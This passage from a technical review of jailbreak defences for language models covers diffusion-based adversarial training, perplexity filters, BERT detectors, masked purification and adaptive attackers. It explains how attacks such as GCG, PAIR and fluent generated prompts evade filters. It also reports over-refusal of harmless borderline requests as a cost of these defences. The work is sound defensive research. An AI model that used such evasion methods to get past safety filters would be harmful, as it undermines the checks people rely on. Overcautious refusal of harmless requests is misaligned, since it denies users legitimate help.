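The average is over the harmful responses and the prompts LLaDA generates for them. The second term compares the original model p₀ with the trained model p on ordinary conversations, and λ sets the weight of this term.

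Suppose the film site's chatbot assigns a probability of 0.2 to an answer that reveals the ending and 0.4 to a refusal. The adversarial loss is log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. The worst change to the embeddings might shift these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, which raises the loss to 1.61. If training brings them to 0.05 and 0.8 under the same change, the loss falls to −2.77. The KL term penalises the chatbot if it also starts refusing to say who directed the film.

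Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the distribution of LLaDA's prompts for a harmful response and the distribution of prompts that precede that response in ordinary text. If the loss always lies between −M and M, its average over LLaDA's prompts is within 2Mε of its average over ordinary text. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2.

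The experiment doesn't quite meet these conditions. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, and the researchers removed the loss thresholds that an earlier version of the training method used. The theorem also covers all of LLaDA's prompts, but the training used only the best 16 of every 1,000. The case for DAT therefore depends on its test results.

### Robustness and wrongful refusals

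The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,600 prompts and tested them on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. An attack succeeded on a request if any response scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT. The "any attack" column also includes sending the unmodified request 1,000 times. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses the same kind of embedding changes as DAT but with a fixed set of prompts.

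| Target and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama, LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama, Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Llama, MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
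| Llama, DAT without embedding changes | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Llama answered 46.4% of harmless requests with either CAT or DAT, but at least one attack worked on 88% of harmful requests with CAT and 36% with DAT. LLaDA's prompts therefore made Llama more robust without making it refuse more harmless requests than CAT did. Qwen, however, answered fewer harmless requests with DAT (46.4%) than with CAT (54.4%).

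The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. All the scores are consistent with a set of 250 requests. If so, DAT reduced the number answered from 165 to 116 on Llama and from 187 to 116 on Qwen. XSTest concentrates on borderline cases, so the models should refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests, but a model that refuses over half of the borderline ones would frustrate many people. Circuit Breakers seems to avoid the problem, but its developers used XSTest in its training.

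Other abilities declined less. Llama's scores on general knowledge and science tests hardly changed, while Qwen fell from 86.2% to 81.6% on the easier of two sets of science questions. Hu and colleagues also varied the training settings and report that DAT resisted the diffusion attack better than CAT and MixAT at any given level of compliance on XSTest.

Prompt variety seems to matter. When the model was trained on one LLaDA prompt per harmful request, the diffusion attack succeeded on 54% of requests, compared with 22% when it was trained on 16. The choice of prompts matters too. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts blocked the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, while training on the 16 least effective blocked it on 39%.

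The second result shows only that successful prompts make better training examples, because Hu and colleagues ranked the prompts by how well they worked on the target. They take the result as evidence that the prompts must resemble ordinary text, but successful prompts from an autoregressive model such as AdvPrompter might work equally well as training examples, which the paper doesn't test.

The headline figures also favour DAT because the strongest attack in the test is the same kind that supplied DAT's training prompts. DAT had no clear advantage against the other attacks. GCG, for example, succeeded on 8% of requests with DAT and 4% with CAT. StrongREJECT was used both to select the training prompts and to score the test, with the lenient cut-off of 0.5 that produced many doubtful successes in the study by Limbach and colleagues.

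Wrongful refusals remain a problem for newer defences, and *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting them as a continuing challenge. Its method, which needs no retraining, measures how widely the target model spreads its attention as it writes and weakens the updates in one layer when the spread exceeds its level for the prompt. The paper reports fewer wrongful refusals than with seven other training-free defences. When the researchers plotted Llama 3.1's internal representations in three dimensions, some jailbreak prompts overlapped with harmless requests from XSTest. This overlap is consistent with the difficulty of blocking jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests, though a three-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full representation.

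### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 300 would pass the first two, although they mean opposite things, and block the third because of a typing error.

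Averaging −log p over a long prompt can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have an average −log p of 3 and ten random ones have an average of 9. The whole prompt then averages 3.6, a perplexity of e^3.6, or about 37. A windowed filter, which checks the prompt in sections of ten tokens, would measure a perplexity of about 8,100 in the nonsense.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters on GCG's prompts with five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so unmodified harmful requests always passed. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the ordinary one missed about 1% on one of the five models. However, the ordinary filter also blocked an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed one blocked 8.9%.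 Jain and colleagues consider this too many to refuse outright and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences, such as automatic paraphrasing.

They then changed GCG so that it also searched for predictable text. The resulting prompts almost always passed the ordinary filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack succeeded about as rarely as the unmodified requests. A shorter attack text succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. In 2023, GCG was evidently poor at finding text that was both predictable and effective.

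Generators that write fluent text can evade perplexity filters. CCJA's prompts for Llama 2 had an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 86, lower than that of the sentence "This film is good". Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would block a great deal of ordinary text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, describes the same weakness in a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails. The filter was very good at detecting an attack that produced unreadable text but did poorly against one that wrote readable text. A perplexity filter is still worth having because it can add almost no computation, since a model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it reads a prompt.

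### BERT as a detector

An encoder can learn to recognise jailbreak prompts from labelled examples. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers on prompts from two existing collections. The dataset had 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts before they added reworded copies. They averaged the results over 30 runs, each with a new split into training and test prompts.

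| Classifier | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, all parameters trained | 98.4% | 1.7% |
| Word frequencies with Extra Trees, a set of decision trees | 96.5% | 4.2% |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 88.7% | 15.1% |
| Fixed BERT representations with logistic regression | 83.8% | 18.9% |

BERT did best only when the researchers trained the whole network. When they used it as a fixed source of representations, it did worse than word frequencies, which suggests that the jailbreaks contained many telltale words. The most common keywords included "openai", "ethical" and "jailbreak". If a masked model reworded a harmful request in ordinary English, the result might contain none of these words.

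The reworded copies may also have made the test easier. The researchers produced them by translating prompts into Spanish and back and then replacing words with synonyms. They don't say whether they split the data before making the copies, so versions of the same prompt could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

To simulate new attacks, Hawkins and colleagues removed all jailbreaks of one type from the training data and tested BERT on that type.

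| Type removed from training | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Claiming to be a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming special access | 0% |
| Pretending to be jailbroken | 4% |
| Making an ethical argument | 8% |

The two types with no misses closely resemble others that stayed in the training data. Ethical arguments were the most distinctive type and the hardest to detect, so a prompt unlike any of these types might evade detection even more often. Another set of BERT classifiers assigned most of the labels, with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some examples of the removed type may have remained in the training data under the wrong label. The test did not include random strings or prompts in other languages.

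Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms in use. The accuracy and miss rate in the first table imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless prompts. If 1,000 of every million prompts were jailbreaks, BERT would catch 983 of them but also flag about 15,000 harmless prompts, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

A BERT detector is also the kind of classifier that BAE and BERT-Attack were built to fool. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test it against such attacks.

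### Masking and refilling a prompt

Masked prediction can also remove an attacker's changes. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) make several copies of a text, mask random words in each and use BERT to fill the blanks. They then run a classifier on every copy and average its predictions.

In the earlier example, BAE changed two words of a nine-word film review to produce "The picture was so slow that I fell asleep", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. If the defence masks three words at random, it masks "picture", "slow" or both in 58% of copies. BERT may put "film" back in place of "picture", and the classifier then returns to the correct label.

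The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers with and without this cleaning. An attack with more candidates per word can choose from more replacements.

| Dataset | Attack | Candidates per word | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | None | | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% |
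| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| AG News | None | | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1% | 22.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered text fell by only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. Cleaning was less effective against BERT-Attack than against TextFooler in every comparison, probably because BERT-Attack chooses words to which BERT assigns high probability, and BERT may well restore the same words. The researchers also trained the classifier to withstand changes to its embeddings, so the masking may not account for the whole improvement.

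*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) trained separate BERT models to fill in masked words and to classify the text, without adversarial training. On AG News, the TextFooler attack with 50 candidates reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 16.5%. With 11 cleaned copies of each text, accuracy under attack was 53.5% when the defence averaged the classifier's probabilities and 84.0% when it revealed only the winning label.

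Much of that second gain probably comes from hiding information, because TextFooler can't identify which edits help if the output is always 100% for one label. An attacker who expected this could switch to a search that needs only the label.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, applied the idea to a chat model. They masked words in each prompt and had the model itself fill them in before it answered. They tested this defence on GCG and PAIR prompts that had succeeded against an undefended Vicuna 13B. With 30% of the words masked, the defended model refused all the GCG prompts and 86% of the PAIR prompts.

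Masking and refilling prompts raised the refusal rate from 28% to 68% when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model. Masking alone raised it to 66%. All the published rates are even numbers, which suggests a test of 50 prompts, so refilling may have stopped only one more attack. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, because the model has to fill in and process several copies of each prompt. Their jailbreak test counted only refusals of harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the defence spoils harmless ones.

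### What masking can guarantee

Random masking can guarantee that a small number of changed words won't alter a classifier's decision. Suppose a text has n words, the defence leaves k of them visible, and an attacker replaces d words. The probability that the mask hides every changed word is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the mask hides all the changes, the original and altered texts look identical, so the classifier must give the same answer to both. If these cases alone supply more than half the votes for the correct label, the attacker can't change the result.

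If a news item has 40 words, five of them changed, and each copy masks 36 words, the mask hides all five changes in 57.3% of copies. If the classifier is right on 95% of those copies, they supply 54.4% of all votes for the correct label, which is a majority. In practice, the defence estimates the votes from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, 95% in Gietz and Kalita's work.

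The guarantee requires masking most of the text. If one word is changed and 30% of the words are masked, the change stays visible in 70% of copies, and the 30% that hide it can't form a majority. Yet Gietz and Kalita's table lists a guarantee against one changed word at masking rates as low as 10%, and against two at 60% and 70%. Their own formula gives no guarantee in the first case and a guarantee against only one changed word in the second. The program may have recorded the first number of changes that failed the test instead of the last that passed.

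Masking more words leaves the classifier less text to work with. Gietz and Kalita cite figures for RanMASK, an earlier method that leaves the blanks unfilled, showing that its accuracy on AG News fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) found that the best masking rate was 90% when the robustness guarantee had to cover changes to a tenth of the words.

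These guarantees cover only word replacements in text given to classifiers with a fixed set of labels. They don't cover added suffixes, templates or entirely new prompts, such as those LLaDA writes. A certificate for one or two replaced words therefore does little to protect a chatbot whose users can write anything.

### Which versions to release

Developers of masked diffusion models could publish only the instruction-tuned versions. Lüdke and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were poor at writing adversarial prompts, so withholding the base versions would make misuse less convenient.

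However, further training may restore the ability, as it did for Fujinuma and Sakaguchi on harmless tasks. Their tests don't show how much training an attacker would need, but anyone with the weights can try, and Jain and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training. Before relying on this kind of release, a developer should retrain the instruction-tuned version with masked prompts and test whether it can write adversarial ones.

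Restricting future releases wouldn't stop people from copying models that are already public, such as the base version of LLaDA that Hu and colleagues used. It would also affect defenders, because DAT needs a model that can infer prompts from responses. A developer could keep the weights private and give vetted researchers access to a hosted base model. This would prevent retraining and let the developer monitor use, but outside researchers would find it harder to check one another's work.

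Restricting new releases of small encoders would achieve even less. BERT is already widely available, and a model can reword a prompt without being able to infer it from a response.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence on old attack prompts can be misleading because it shows only whether the defence stops attacks designed without it in mind. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a safety instruction placed before the user's text made Llama 2 block 86.3% of attacks developed without that instruction, but almost none when the researchers developed the attacks again with it in place. A perplexity filter separated the original attacks perfectly from ordinary prompts, but new attacks had perplexities well below those of ordinary prompts.

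An attacker can adapt to a defence without having its code. They can learn roughly what it blocks by sending many prompts and keeping those that pass. Lin and colleagues' BERT-based attack regained much of its success once they adapted it to a safety classifier.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) includes an adaptive attacker in the design of its defence. A program searches for a short text to add to every prompt. It regularly selects the jailbreak that works best against the current text, then changes the text to make refusal more likely. The paper reports attack success rates on JailbreakBench of 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama 2. The method prepares a model only for the attacks in its collection and similar ones, so the defence needs to be tested again for each new kind of attack.

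It isn't always realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defences. Jain and colleagues argue that a company can keep its model's weights and filters private, and that someone with the weights could remove the safety training instead of looking for prompts. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget, and their own tests allowed 513,000 runs of the target models, the same number as the original GCG attack. On this view, a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks require much more computing, even if it can't stop them all. The developer should then report how the success rate grows with the attacker's budget.

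Hu and colleagues tested DAT only with LLaDA prompts that weren't adapted to DAT. A harder test would use the method of Limbach and colleagues, who trained LLaDA on a judge's scores of the target's responses. If the generator learned from its failures against a DAT-trained model, it might find prompts unlike the 1,600 used in that model's training.
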